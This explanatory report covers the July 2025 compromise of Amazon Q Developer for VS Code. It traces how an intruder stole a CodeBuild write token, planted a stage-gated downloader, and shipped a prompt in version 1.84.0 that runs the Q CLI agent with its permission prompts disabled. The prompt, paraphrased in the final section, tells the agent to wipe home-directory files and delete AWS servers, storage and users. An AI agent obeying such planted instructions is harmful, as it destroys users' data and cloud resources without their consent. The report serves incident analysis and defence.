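# The July 2025 wiper-prompt compromise of the Amazon Q Developer extension

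## What was Amazon Q Developer, and how did its code reach users?

In July 2025 an intruder planted code in the public repository of Amazon Q Developer for Visual Studio Code, an AI assistant for programmers, and Amazon shipped that code to users in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start an AI agent on the user's machine and instruct it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon reports no damage. Its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error kept the code from changing anything in AWS services or customers' systems.

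### One name, two programs

Amazon Q Developer was an extension, or installable add-on, for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free code editor from Microsoft. According to the front page of AWS's repository, the extension suggested code as the programmer typed and answered questions about a project in a chat panel. AWS's *Document history for Amazon Q Developer User Guide* lists 1 May 2025 as the date it added "agentic chat", in which the language model takes steps on the machine as well as proposing text. According to AWS's product page, *Amazon Q Developer*, the extension could read and write local files, generate diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old code with new) and run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. AWS offered a free tier with a monthly limit on chats and a paid tier at $19 per user per month. It also made versions for other editors, but its bulletin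 names only version 1.84.0 of the VS Code extension as affected.

Developers install the Q command-line agent separately from the extension and start it by typing `q` in a terminal, the window for entering shell commands. According to Kiro Community's help pages, Windows users must first set up WSL, a layer that runs Linux programs. After the user writes a request, the agent works in a loop in which the model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. According to *Built-in Tools*, a page of AWS's manual for the agent, `execute_bash` runs a shell command, `fs_read` and `fs_write` read and change files, and `use_aws` makes calls to Amazon's cloud services.

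That last tool lets the agent act on systems beyond the developer's laptop. Developers who manage cloud systems from the command line usually keep access keys on their own machines, and an agent that makes calls with those keys can do whatever the keys allow, including deleting servers and stored data. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) quotes John Cranney of the security-training company Secure Code Warrior as saying that agentic coding tools in general work within the privilege level of the developer who runs them.

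The incident involved both the extension and the command-line agent, `q`, which Amazon's naming makes easy to confuse. The intruder planted code in the extension but wanted to use the command-line agent rather than the extension's own chat. The security company JFrog explained in *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) that the new code added a function to the extension that called the agent. This happened when the extension started up inside the editor, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry for the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The code therefore had no agent to start on a machine that had the extension but not `q`.

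AWS is retiring the product in favour of Kiro, its newer development environment. AWS closed the extension to new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support on 30 April 2027, according to its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Until then, the extension remains on sale to existing subscribers and gets critical fixes. The command-line agent became Kiro CLI in November 2025.

### Permission prompts and instructions to the model

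Programmers use the word "prompt" both for text given to a model and for a question that a program displays to a person. A permission prompt is the second kind. Before the agent uses a tool that could do harm, the program stops, shows the user what it is about to do, and waits for an answer. This gives the user a chance to refuse the command, because the model chooses its next step from text that it may misread or that somebody hostile may have written.

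By default, the Q command-line agent reads files without asking, but asks before it runs a shell command, writes a file or calls a cloud service. According to Kiro's documentation for the agent's successor, the user can allow the action, deny it, or trust the tool for the rest of the session. The documentation advises against trusting the shell tool in sensitive environments, where the user wants to review every command, and against trusting the cloud tool around production resources (the live systems that serve customers). AWS added a `/tools` command for managing these permissions in April 2025, three months before the incident.

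A user can also turn the questions off with the option `--trust-all-tools`, which, according to Kiro, lets the model use any tool without confirmation. Another option, `--no-interactive`, makes the agent print its response without opening a conversation, which is useful when a script starts the agent with nobody there to type. The agent's help text, which the GitHub user jsamuel1 reproduced in *Update script for latest q cli releases*, warns that a non-interactive run fails if a tool requires permission, unless the user has trusted all tools. Using the two options together is ordinary, and Kiro Community's help pages give the pair as the way to run the agent non-interactively. But any program that can run a shell command on the developer's machine can also use them, and it then has an agent with the developer's own rights and no one checking its actions. The security company Zenity reviewed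 the public record for Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* and found that the planted code contained both options.

Text can reach the model as a system prompt or as a user message, and the two have different standing. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before any user message, typically setting out its role and limits. Since the end of July 2025, users of the Q command-line agent have been able to define custom agents, whose configuration file has a field for a system prompt, according to the AWS manual. The help text describes text that follows the command on the command line as "The first question to ask", so the model receives it as the opening message, as if the user had typed it.

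The planted code passed the intruder's text to the command-line tool `q` as an ordinary argument. The text opens like a system prompt, telling the model that it is an AI agent with certain tools. But the intruder did not need to rewrite the standing instructions of Amazon's assistant, only to run a command in the developer's name.

### From a proposed change to a release

The extension's source code is in the aws-toolkit-vscode repository on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. A repository stores a project's files and their history. This one also holds the AWS Toolkit, another Amazon extension for VS Code. Anyone can read it, and AWS invites outsiders to contribute.

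The history consists of commits. Each commit records one change to the files, with an author's name, a time and a short message. It also has a long identifier, but people usually quote only the first seven characters. A branch is a named line of commits that grows as developers add to it. The main branch was named `master` in July 2025. A tag is a name attached to one commit, usually to mark the exact code behind a release, such as v1.84.0.

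An outsider cannot normally commit to `master`. Under AWS's contribution guide, a contributor usually makes a personal copy of the repository (a fork), commits edits there, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the change. Opening one requires no special trust and alters nothing in the project. The change enters `master` only when someone with write permission merges it, ideally after a maintainer has reviewed the code. If the repository's settings allow it, people and programs with write permission can also commit directly to a branch without a pull request.

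Amazon uses its own build service, CodeBuild, to compile, test and package code automatically, and also sells the service to customers. Each CodeBuild project specifies where to get the source, what environment to set up, which commands to run and where to put the output, according to AWS's FAQ. Under the contribution guide, a CodeBuild job runs all the tests on every pull request and reports the result on the request's page. The build service therefore handles code from strangers before any maintainer has accepted it.

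To do this without a person logging in, the service uses a GitHub access token, a secret string that lets a program act on a repository with whatever permissions its owner gave it. According to AWS's CodeBuild documentation, *GitHub and GitHub Enterprise Server access token*, the service needs these permissions to fetch source code from private repositories and to manage webhooks, the automatic messages by which GitHub notifies it of a new pull request or commit. It also needs them to report each build's status to GitHub, so that a pass or failure appears next to the change.

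None of this work requires permission to change source code. For the newer "fine-grained" tokens, AWS lists only read access to a repository's contents. For older tokens, it specifies the `repo` permission, which grants full control of private repositories. A build service can therefore hold a token with far more access than it needs, and anyone who obtains the token gets that access. In the first press report, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder claimed simply to have submitted a pull request. AWS, however, found that the intruder had committed the code using what it called an "inappropriately scoped" access token from the extension's CodeBuild configuration.

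Once a change is on `master`, it is due to be included in the next version. A packaging script compiles the source and bundles it into a single .vsix file, the format that VS Code installs. The project's automation also publishes a test .vsix file from `master` and keeps it up to date with the newest commit, without a human deciding to release it. The packaging scripts are in the same repository as the product's code, so a commit can change how Amazon builds the extension as well as what the extension does.

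### From the marketplace to the user's machine

Amazon distributes finished releases through the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, Microsoft's online catalogue of extensions. VS Code automatically checks for extension updates, installs them and then asks the user to reload the editor, as described in VS Code's *Extension Marketplace*. This gets security fixes onto machines quickly, but also bad releases. In July 2025, VS Code did not wait before installing a new version. GitHub (2026), in its notes on the June 2026 releases, announced that VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a newly published version, and InfoQ (2026) reported that the delay is on by default.

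Press accounts of the incident often cited close to a million installations. Red Hot Cyber's *A hacker compromises Amazon Q* (2025) reported more than 950,000 and SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) more than 964,000, both from Microsoft's public statistics. SC Media said its figure counted installations since the extension joined the marketplace. That total therefore includes people who tried the extension once and dropped it, and it does not show how many received version 1.84.0.

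That number must be smaller, but the installation figures don't show by how much. According to Zenity Labs' timeline, Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July 2025 at 20:29 UTC and its replacement, 1.85.0, about 31 hours later. A developer who did not open VS Code in between could have updated straight from 1.83.0 to 1.85.0 and never received the planted code. Some people did receive it, since AWS confirmed that the code had gone out with the extension and told customers to remove every remaining copy of 1.84.0.

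## How did an outsider get write access to Amazon's repository?

The intruder and AWS have each explained how an outsider got write permission to aws-toolkit-vscode, and both explanations start with a pull request.

The intruder told 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access" and had received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They inserted their code on 13 July. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, quoted this account on his blog, mbgsec (2025), then looked for evidence of it. The quoted passage doesn't explain why a pull request would produce credentials.

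AWS (2025) explained how the intruder got access on 25 July in bulletin AWS-2025-016, *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*. Security researchers had shown the company that someone could submit a pull request, wait for CodeBuild to build it automatically, and copy the repository's access token from the build environment's memory. While investigating, AWS found that an intruder had already used this technique against AWS's own repositories. On the evening of 25 July, AWS also rewrote its earlier bulletin about the extension to say that the intruder had used the token to commit the planted code.

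| | The intruder's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A pull request from an account with no access | A pull request that CodeBuild built automatically |
| Date of that step | End of June 2025 | None given |
| What it yielded | "Admin credentials" | An access token with write permission, copied from memory |
| How the planted code went in | The intruder inserted it on 13 July | The intruder committed it with the token |

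### How far the accounts agree

In both accounts, a person without access opened a pull request, got a credential as a result, and later used it to put code into the repository. The accounts differ on how freely Amazon gave the credential away and how much access it allowed.

"On a silver platter" suggests a gift, while AWS described a theft that required the intruder to write code. The phrase may just be a boast about how little stood in the way. The claim of "admin" access is harder to check. On GitHub, a person with write permission can add commits, and an administrator can also change the repository's settings and decide who else gets access. AWS has confirmed only that the intruder could commit. It has not published the token's full permissions, which Bargury asked for in The Stack, a technology news site. Admin access is plausible, though. *CodeBreach*, a January 2026 report from the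 cloud-security company Wiz, describes how its researchers later took a token from the build environment of a different AWS repository and used it to make themselves administrators there.

Amazon did not merge a malicious pull request in either account, although many people told the story that way. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, commented before AWS had explained anything. He called the intruder "hardly a credible source" but assumed the pull request from the unknown account contained the malicious code. The Stack quoted his short version, in which a hacker submitted a pull request and "It got merged." The confusion continued after the bulletins were published. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* has a subheading about a prompt "injected via pull request", though the article also reports the misuse of the token.

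Toulas (2025) made a better guess in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, a story for the security news site BleepingComputer. The story quoted the first version of AWS's bulletin, which mentioned replaced credentials but not how anyone had obtained them. Toulas suggested that a misconfigured workflow or poor permission management had let the intruder gain access through the pull request, and AWS's later explanation involved both.

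The dates the intruder gave count against the claim that Amazon merged a pull request containing the wiper prompt. If Amazon had merged it in late June, the intruder would have had no use for credentials and no reason to insert the code two weeks later. According to AWS, the intruder got the token when CodeBuild ran the pull request, so it didn't matter whether a maintainer then merged, rejected or ignored it. AWS has not said which happened.

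How the code entered the repository matters for deciding what went wrong. If Amazon had merged it from a pull request, a maintainer would have accepted code that visibly contained an instruction to wipe the user's machine. An intruder with a write-access token can add code without a maintainer's approval, so more careful review of pull requests would not necessarily have helped.

### From a pull request to a stolen token

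Each CodeBuild project has filters that determine which webhook events start a build. *Implementing Defense-in-Depth Security for AWS CodeBuild Pipelines*, a guide AWS published after the incident, includes an example of a risky filter that starts a build whenever anyone creates, updates or reopens a pull request. On a public repository, this lets anyone with a GitHub account start a build. AWS has not published the filter that aws-toolkit-vscode had at the time, but the repository's contribution guide describes a CodeBuild test run on every pull request.

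Building and testing a project involves running code from its repository, including its tests and build scripts. The list of outside packages can matter as much, because installing a package may run code that came with it. A contributor can edit all of these files in a pull request. According to Wiz, anyone who controls the source code can run any command in most build systems.

CodeBuild takes its commands from a file called a buildspec. For public repositories, AWS's manual advises keeping that file outside the repository, where a pull request cannot change it. This partial defence removes a contributor's most direct way to run commands on the build machine. But if the buildspec runs the project's tests, the machine still runs whatever tests the contributor has written.

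The build environment also held the GitHub token. According to Wiz, CodeBuild's GitHub credentials are in the environment's memory by default. The token has to be there in usable form because the program using it must send it to GitHub. Keeping it out of logs and settings files therefore doesn't stop a second program on the same machine from copying it in a memory dump, if that program has enough rights to read the first one's memory. Wiz researcher Yuval Avrahami described the situation in CyberWire's *A subtle flaw, a massive blast radius* (2026) as having one's code running "next to the GitHub credentials".

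GitHub accepts a token from whoever presents it, so once the intruder had copied this one, they didn't need an account with access to the project. The copy kept working after the build ended and, if the intruder's dates are right, was still valid about two weeks after the pull request. Matt Moore, a co-founder of the software-security company Chainguard, argued in The Stack for credentials that expire quickly. A token that expired at the end of the build would have been useless by 13 July, although an attacker with a script ready could have used it while the build was running.

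A maintainer might never have seen the code that took the token. The Stack described a common way to hide such code. The attacker opens a harmless-looking pull request, adds a hostile commit, lets the automatic build run, and then removes the commit with a force-push, a Git command that replaces a branch's history. A reviewer who opens the request later sees only the harmless changes. Nobody has shown that the intruder did this, but a filter that starts a build on every update to a pull request makes it possible.

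### Two failures that the intruder needed together

Amazon ran outsiders' code on a machine that held a secret credential, and it had given that credential permission to change the source code. Avoiding either mistake would probably have blocked this route into the repository.

If CodeBuild had run the same pull request with a token that had only the minimum permissions in AWS's guide, the intruder could have stolen the token just as easily but done little more than post false build results. Such a token can read the source code, which is already open to anyone in a public repository. It can also read basic facts about the repository and write status messages, but AWS wrote that it "cannot push code".

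If CodeBuild had built pull requests only from users on a trusted list, the intruder's pull request would not have started a build, and so would not have reached the token. Giving the token write access would still have been a needless risk, because a trusted developer might unknowingly bring in a hostile package.

AWS wrote in its bulletin that the technique led to unapproved changes where a project also lacked "sufficient repository controls". GitHub lets a project protect a branch, for example by requiring another person to approve each change before it is merged. Moore named branch protection among the measures that might have prevented the attack. AWS has not said what rules applied to `master`, or whether the token's owner was exempt from them.

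This could be called a flaw in CodeBuild or a mistake in using it, depending partly on whether one looks at Amazon as the service's supplier or as its customer, since it was both. In the bulletin, AWS treated the memory extraction as an issue with CodeBuild itself, present in every region where it sells the service. In its later guide, AWS stressed that customers are responsible for how they configure their builds and who can trigger them. CodeBuild kept the token where a build could access it, and the team behind the extension used a token with write access.

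Before the incident, AWS advised customers who made their builds public to limit who could trigger them and to review all pull requests. This advice appears in an April 2024 copy of CodeBuild's reference text on HexDocs, a documentation site. AWS's advice on tokens was less helpful, because its manual still asks for the `repo` permission on the older type of GitHub token. A team that followed it would have had a token with write access. AWS has not disclosed which type of token the intruder stole.

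In the bulletin AWS announced additional protections against memory dumps, for builds that run in unprivileged containers (isolated environments without special control over the machine beneath them). It did not present these as a complete answer. Since a build runs the contributor's code, AWS warned, that code has access to anything the build environment has access to. It "strongly" advised customers not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically, and gave them three ways to stop:

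- turn off builds that start from webhooks
- filter out pull request events
- allow such builds only for trusted users

AWS also advised customers who had exposed a token with write permission to replace it and to search their repository's logs for unusual activity by the credentials they had given CodeBuild. For public projects that wanted to keep testing strangers' code, it recommended another CodeBuild feature, which runs jobs through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system. According to AWS's guide, this feature isolates the repository credentials from the build environment, so projects could test outsiders' code automatically without putting the token within their reach.

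### The second repository and the Chinese researchers

The theft went beyond the extension. AWS wrote in the bulletin that the intruder had extracted "the source code repository access token" for both the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code and the AWS SDK for .NET. The SDK is a library that lets programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform use Amazon's cloud services. The singular "token" suggests that one token gave access to both repositories, although AWS could also have meant one for each.

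Bargury pointed out in a follow-up on mbgsec that even in the first repository, the intruder could have altered the AWS Toolkit as well as Amazon Q. Malicious code in the SDK could have been worse, since developers build such libraries into software they give to customers. AWS has reported no planted code in the SDK. An Amazon spokesperson told Toulas that the company had fixed the issue in both repositories and that SDK users did not need to do anything more. Bargury told The Stack that, according to his research, the weakness had affected AWS repositories well beyond these two, but he did not list them there.

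The researchers who reported the technique work at the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AWS thanked the institute for coordinated disclosure, which means telling a supplier about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before the details become public. AWS did not name the researchers or say when they reported it. The institute's report was separate from the intruder's attack, and no public evidence connects them. The Stack noted that Chinese rules require researchers to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, and wrote that several attackers appeared to know about this one. It offered no evidence of a leak, and said the intruder appeared to speak Turkish.

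No paper by the institute's researchers on the CodeBuild flaw seems to be public. The nearest published work is *The Illusion of Isolation*, a 2025 talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2025) reported that many build platforms were not designed with isolation as a priority, and they found several flaws that let an attacker run code remotely in products including Atlassian Bamboo and GoCD. At least one of the three speakers listed the same institute as an employer. However, the abstract does not mention CodeBuild, and it is not known whether any of the speakers made the report to AWS.

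NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the code planted in version 1.84.0 of the extension and tells users to upgrade. The Stack, however, gave CVE-2025-8217 as the number of the CodeBuild vulnerability that the Chinese team had found. AWS's wording probably caused the mix-up, because its CodeBuild bulletin describes the theft of the token and then gives the number "for this".

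### The missing pull request

Bargury looked for the late-June pull request in GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub's public repositories that keeps its entries after people delete the originals. He had the account name lkmanka58 from the malicious commits of 13 July, so he searched for anything that account had done in aws-toolkit-vscode during June 2025. He found nothing. In his follow-up he added that there had been no deleted pull requests in June either, but he didn't show how he had checked.

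The intruder's claim could still be true, because the search covered only one account, one repository and one month. The intruder mentioned "a random account", which may not have been lkmanka58, and a person planning to steal a token has good reason to use a throwaway name. They may also have been wrong about the date by a few days. If a single token gave access to both repositories, a pull request to the .NET repository could have exposed it, although that would contradict 404 Media's report that the request went to the extension's own repository.

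A search for deleted pull requests could also miss the intruder's request. If the intruder removed the hostile commit with a force-push, the request could still be on GitHub today, closed and looking harmless. The commit may also be recoverable. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reported on work by the researcher Sharon Brizinov, who scanned every force-push in the archive since 2020 and found live secrets in commits that developers thought they had erased. To use this method here, an investigator would first have to identify the intruder among many outside contributors.

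Bargury found that lkmanka58 had created a repository on 13 June called `code_whisperer`, after the former name of Amazon's coding assistant. Its code tried to log in to an AWS account by assuming a role with the same name. Bargury did not say whose account it was. The repository shows an interest in Amazon's assistant and in AWS credentials about two weeks before the date the intruder gave for the pull request, but it does not explain how the intruder got the token. Bargury had read the code only a day before the user and the repository disappeared from GitHub.

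The pull request does not appear to have surfaced since. Bargury told The Stack after the bulletins came out that he had still not seen the commit used to steal the token. Wiz wrote in January 2026 that the intruder had used a pull request to run code in CodeBuild, and Avrahami repeated this to CyberWire in March, but neither pointed to the request itself. AWS can inspect its own build logs and the activity of its own tokens. Wiz later showed that the technique works by using it on another AWS repository, but outsiders have only AWS's findings and the intruder's word that it was used in this case.

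## How did the planted code get into the released extension?

Outsiders know much more about what happened after the token was stolen. The times below come from a timeline that Michael Bargury compiled using the commit history and GH Archive, and that Zenity Labs republished. They are in UTC, seven hours ahead of Amazon's headquarters in Seattle.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | The user lkmanka58 posts an angry complaint about Amazon Q |
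| 13 July, 19:26 | Commit efee962, under the name atonaamz, adds the file `scripts/extensionNode.bk` |
| 13 July, 19:41 | The account aws-toolkit-automation creates a tag called "stability" |
| 13 July, 20:10 | Commit 1294b38, under the name lkmanka58, puts the prompt in that file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | Commit 678851b, under the name lkmanka58, adds a downloader to the packaging script on `master` |
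| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Pull request #7710 reverts commit 678851b |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |

### An hour's work on a Sunday

In a GitHub issue (a bug report or comment on a project's page) posted on the morning of Sunday, 13 July 2025, a user called Amazon Q deceptive and accused it of pretending to use functions that did not exist. The intruder later told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", but the issue suggests that annoyance with the product also played a part.

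The timeline has no entries for the next eleven and a half hours. Then, between 19:26 and 20:30, around lunchtime in Seattle, all the parts of the attack went into the repository.

The names on the commits are weak evidence of who made them. Git, which records the repository's history, takes the author's name from settings on the committer's computer, so anybody can commit under any name. GitHub separately checks the credential used to upload the commit. The intruder could therefore have uploaded commits with Amazon's token, as AWS says, and still have left the name lkmanka58 on them.

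This matters most for atonaamz, the name on the first commit. That commit's message was "fix(amazonq): use stable backup", and Bargury found nothing harmful in the file it added. The intruder then edited that file and, in the last commit of the evening, reused the message from another atonaamz commit. Bargury asked whether atonaamz was a bystander whose name the intruder had used as cover, and nobody has publicly answered. The account's owner may have added the file for an ordinary reason or may not have been involved. No public evidence shows that they did anything wrong.

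The tag is better evidence, because GH Archive records the account that GitHub authenticated, which was aws-toolkit-automation. Bargury thought a user had started an automated job by hand. But the stolen token may have belonged to this account, and the intruder may have used it to create the tag. AWS has not said whose token it was, but the token Wiz later took from another AWS repository belonged to a similar account, aws-sdk-js-automation.

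The tag existed 29 minutes before the commit with the prompt. A tag marks one commit, so somebody must have moved this one afterwards for it to lead to the prompt, but no entry records a move. The time on the commit could instead be wrong, since it also comes from the committer's computer.

### The downloader and the tag

The intruder put a small downloader with nothing destructive in it on `master`, and put the prompt in the backup file for the downloader to fetch through the tag.

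Koi, a company that tracks malicious extensions, published the source of the downloader. It is a function called `preparePackager`, part of a 67-line change to the packaging script, and it works as follows:

1. When the packaging script runs, the function looks at the path of the current folder. If the path does not contain "amazonq", the function stops. This leaves the AWS Toolkit, the repository's other extension, untouched.
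2. The function reads `STAGE`, a setting that the build system passes to the programs it runs. Unless the value is `prod`, for production, the function stops.
3. It downloads `scripts/extensionNode.bk` from the commit that the "stability" tag marks.
4. It saves the download as `src/extensionNode.ts`, replacing the genuine source file of that name.

The build then compiled the replacement file as if Amazon's developers had written it. The extension runs code in this file when it starts. One line in the backup copy, which looked to Bargury like leftover debugging code, ran `pwd`, a harmless command that prints the name of the current folder. The intruder changed that line to run `q` with the prompt and the options that turn off permission questions. The ordinary startup code remained, so the extension could still work as a coding assistant.

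The check on `STAGE` hid the prompt during development. Local builds and tests used the genuine file, so Amazon's developers could test the extension thoroughly without running the code that would reach customers. The test packages that the project automatically publishes from `master` would also have been clean, unless the automation that makes them sets `STAGE` to `prod`.

Using a tag also meant that the intruder could have changed the prompt without making another commit to `master`. The build fetched the file only at the time of packaging, so they could have moved the tag to a different version of the file at any point in the four days before the release. The tag has since disappeared from GitHub, which makes version 1.84.0 hard to reproduce, because a production build from its source now requests a file that is no longer at that address.

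### What a reviewer would have seen

Somebody reading `master` would have seen a function that downloads a source file from the internet during a production build and overwrites one the developers wrote, but not the prompt, the `q` command or any instruction to delete things. Anderson, in *Compromised Amazon Q extension told AI to delete everything*, a story for the news site The Register, called the commit "obviously suspicious" because of this function, but Koi thought it looked "completely routine".

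Koi was referring to the commit's title, and Anderson to its code. The intruder had copied the title from d1959b9, a harmless commit under the name atonaamz that fixed how the extension requests code suggestions. The two commits also had the same author date. Someone scrolling through the project's history could have mistaken the second commit for a developer redoing or correcting the first.

Anyone who opened the commit would have seen the mismatch, because a fix to code suggestions should not require a change to the packaging script. But the download address might have reassured a hurried reader. In the code that Koi published, the address is that of Amazon's own repository, aws/aws-toolkit-vscode, although Koi wrote that the file came from a repository the attacker controlled. The file's name ended in `.bk`, a common abbreviation for a backup, and the tag was called "stability", so the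 change could look like a clumsy way to restore a version that was known to work. An unsure reviewer could have opened the address and read the prompt in plain English.

The team had time to notice the commit. It was on `master` from Sunday until Amazon released 1.84.0 on Thursday afternoon, Seattle time, but nobody has reported noticing it before the release. A more careful attacker would have left a shorter gap. Wiz pointed out that AWS releases its JavaScript library every week, so somebody with access to the library's repository could add malicious code right before a release.

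### Did anyone approve the commit?

Sources disagree about how the commit reached `master`, so it is unclear whether Amazon asked anyone to review it. According to Koi, lkmanka58 submitted the downloader in a pull request on 13 July, the request passed Amazon's review, and AWS later removed the request, leaving only the commit. Tom's Hardware also reported that the prompt arrived in a pull request (*Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*). But AWS says the intruder committed the code with the stolen token.

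Koi does not give a number, a copy or an archive entry for the pull request. Koi could be right that it has disappeared, because The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's pull requests and other activity. But GH Archive still has the issue that lkmanka58 posted that day, which is gone from GitHub, and it should have kept a pull request too. Bargury's timeline contains no such request. He listed how 678851b reached `master` as unsolved, and AWS later gave an answer in its bulletin.

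Koi's own timeline also fits poorly with the idea that a reviewer let the code through. It lists lkmanka58 as the person who merged the pull request, which requires write permission. If that is correct, the intruder already had the access that AWS describes and could have opened the pull request and merged it with the stolen token, without persuading a maintainer. Koi would then be right that there was a pull request but wrong that a reviewer let it through.

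A direct commit is therefore the more likely explanation, although the evidence for it is mainly AWS's own statements. Later accounts add little. PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code* reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, the intruder made the commit with a token, but the wording closely follows AWS's bulletin. AWS could settle the question by publishing the log entry for the upload of 678851b, including the credential used.

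Anderson also suggested that AWS may rely too much on AI to check code and too little on people. He mentioned recent layoffs at AWS and a remark by the intruder about overworked developers. But he wrote before AWS disclosed the misuse of the token, and he had no direct evidence of how AWS had checked this commit. If the intruder committed directly to `master`, there may have been no review by either a person or an AI.

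### What failed at release

Amazon had a review process for this repository and used it to remove the planted code. Pull request #7710 had three reviewers, which Bargury found unusual compared with the requests before and after it. But the project's settings let anyone with the stolen token commit directly to `master` without review. A direct commit also skips the tests that CodeBuild runs on every pull request, although those tests would not have detected the planted code, because the downloader did not act during them.

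The production build then ran a script that brought in a file from outside the source it was supposed to package. The script could reach the internet and overwrite source files, and the build continued after `extensionNode.ts` stopped matching the version on `master`. Reviewing source code protects users only if the product is built from that same code, and a maintainer who read the genuine file in full would not have seen the version that Amazon shipped. A rule against fetching code from unknown sites would have allowed the download because it came from Amazon's own repository.

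Amazon then published the package without catching the malicious code. AWS wrote that the code "was automatically included in a release", which could mean that the whole release ran without human involvement, or only that the release took in whatever was on `master` at the time. AWS has not described the release steps or said whether somebody had to approve the finished package.

Someone who inspected the package could have found the prompt. Amazon's packaging tool normally shortens the names in the code to save space, and AWS's contribution guide says that only debugging packages skip this step. The startup code excerpt that Koi published has shortened names, including a function called `hr`, so it appears to come from the finished extension. The shortening did not change the prompt, which was still readable English and included the commands for deleting cloud servers and user accounts.

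### How long were users exposed?

The downloader was on `master` from 20:30 on 13 July to 23:21 on 18 July, or five days and nearly three hours. Version 1.84.0 was the newest release from 20:29 on 17 July to 03:58 on 19 July, or about 31 and a half hours. The shorter period better measures the risk to users, because Amazon had not shipped the planted code before that release. However, anyone who made their own production build from `master` during the longer period could also have picked up the prompt. AWS's instruction to update covered "any forked or derivative copies".

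Press reports gave both "two days" and "five days", often without saying what they were measuring. Tom's Hardware counted five days from when the instructions were planted to when they were removed, which is correct for the repository. Koi applied the five days to version 1.84, but Amazon released that version four days after the commit. Koi also wrote that the malicious version was available for nearly a week, which is inconsistent with the release times.

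The two-day figure refers to how long the release was available. Anderson wrote that the bad version was on the marketplace for two days, and Last Week in AWS put it at roughly two. Amazon released 1.84.0 on Thursday afternoon, Seattle time, and its replacement on Friday evening. The release dates, 17 and 19 July, look two days apart only if one ignores the hours. The security news site CyberInsider reported "at least 48 hours", which is more than 16 hours too long according to the timeline it cited.

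Some reports also got the dates wrong. Anderson dated 1.84.0 to 19 July and its replacement to 21 July. Toulas dated the replacement to 24 July, the day after Amazon reportedly heard from security researchers, which would have left users exposed for a week. He may have inferred this from AWS's bulletin, which mentioned the new version after the researchers' report but gave no date for either. GitHub's release times are more reliable than either account.

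The marketplace offered the planted code for an estimated 31 and a half hours. That estimate uses times from GitHub, and the marketplace may have received each version somewhat later. AWS has removed 1.84.0 from its distribution channels but has not said when. Machines that had already installed 1.84.0 kept it until VS Code or the user replaced it, which could have been well after 19 July if the user had turned off automatic updates.

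The period included all of Friday's working day in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Because VS Code updates extensions automatically, a developer who used the extension that day could easily have received 1.84.0. Amazon and Microsoft, which runs the marketplace, have not published a download count for that version. CyberInsider wrote that thousands of users had downloaded it but gave no source, while Koi acknowledged that the number was unknown.

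## What was the injected prompt meant to do, and why did it fail?

Each time version 1.84.0 of the extension started, it also ran the line that the intruder had added to its startup code. Koi published that line together with the prompt. It gave the operating system a shell command of this form:

`q --trust-all-tools --no-interactive "the prompt"`

With those two options, the agent would not ask for permission or open a conversation. If it had started, it would have run in the background while the extension continued loading. The planted code ignored the command's output, so the user would have seen no report of the agent's progress.

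### The instructions to the agent

The prompt is a single paragraph of a little over 100 words. The intruder began by telling the model that it was an AI agent with file tools and the bash shell. The model's goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. It was to start with the user's home directory, where developers usually keep their documents and projects, and ignore hidden directories. It was to keep going until it had finished, record its deletions in `/tmp/CLEANER.LOG`, and clear the user's configuration files.

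The intruder then instructed the agent to look for AWS profiles, the named sets of credentials and settings that Amazon's command-line tools keep on a developer's machine, and use them to list and delete whatever it found in the cloud. The intruder gave three example commands: `ec2 terminate-instances`, which permanently removes rented servers, `s3 rm`, which deletes stored files, and `iam delete-user`, which deletes user accounts. The intruder also told the agent to consult Amazon's documentation where necessary and handle errors properly.

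The prompt told the agent to spare hidden directories, which Corey Quinn, in Last Week in AWS, compared to the manners of "a considerate digital arsonist". Amazon's tools normally store profiles in `.aws`, a hidden directory inside the home directory, so an agent that first deleted everything in the home directory would have destroyed the keys it needed for the cloud. Nobody knows whether the intruder had thought of this.

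### A prompt for a separate program

The prompt was meant for the separate Q command-line interface (CLI) agent, and the intruder left the extension's own system prompt alone. However, PointGuard AI, a security company, wrote that the intruder "injected a system prompt into the extension", and similar descriptions are common. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) described the text as something for Amazon Q to interpret once it was part of the product. AWS's first bulletin, as quoted by Toulas, was closer to the facts, saying that the commit "targeted Q Developer CLI command execution".

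A developer who opened the chat panel in version 1.84.0 was therefore talking to Amazon's ordinary assistant. Nothing typed there could have triggered the deletion, and avoiding the panel would not have protected anyone, because the planted line ran at startup.

The same confusion affects Koi's question about why Amazon had gone on distributing a broken product. Koi understood Amazon to have said that the extension was "non-functional" at the time, but AWS wrote in its bulletin only that the malicious code had failed to execute.

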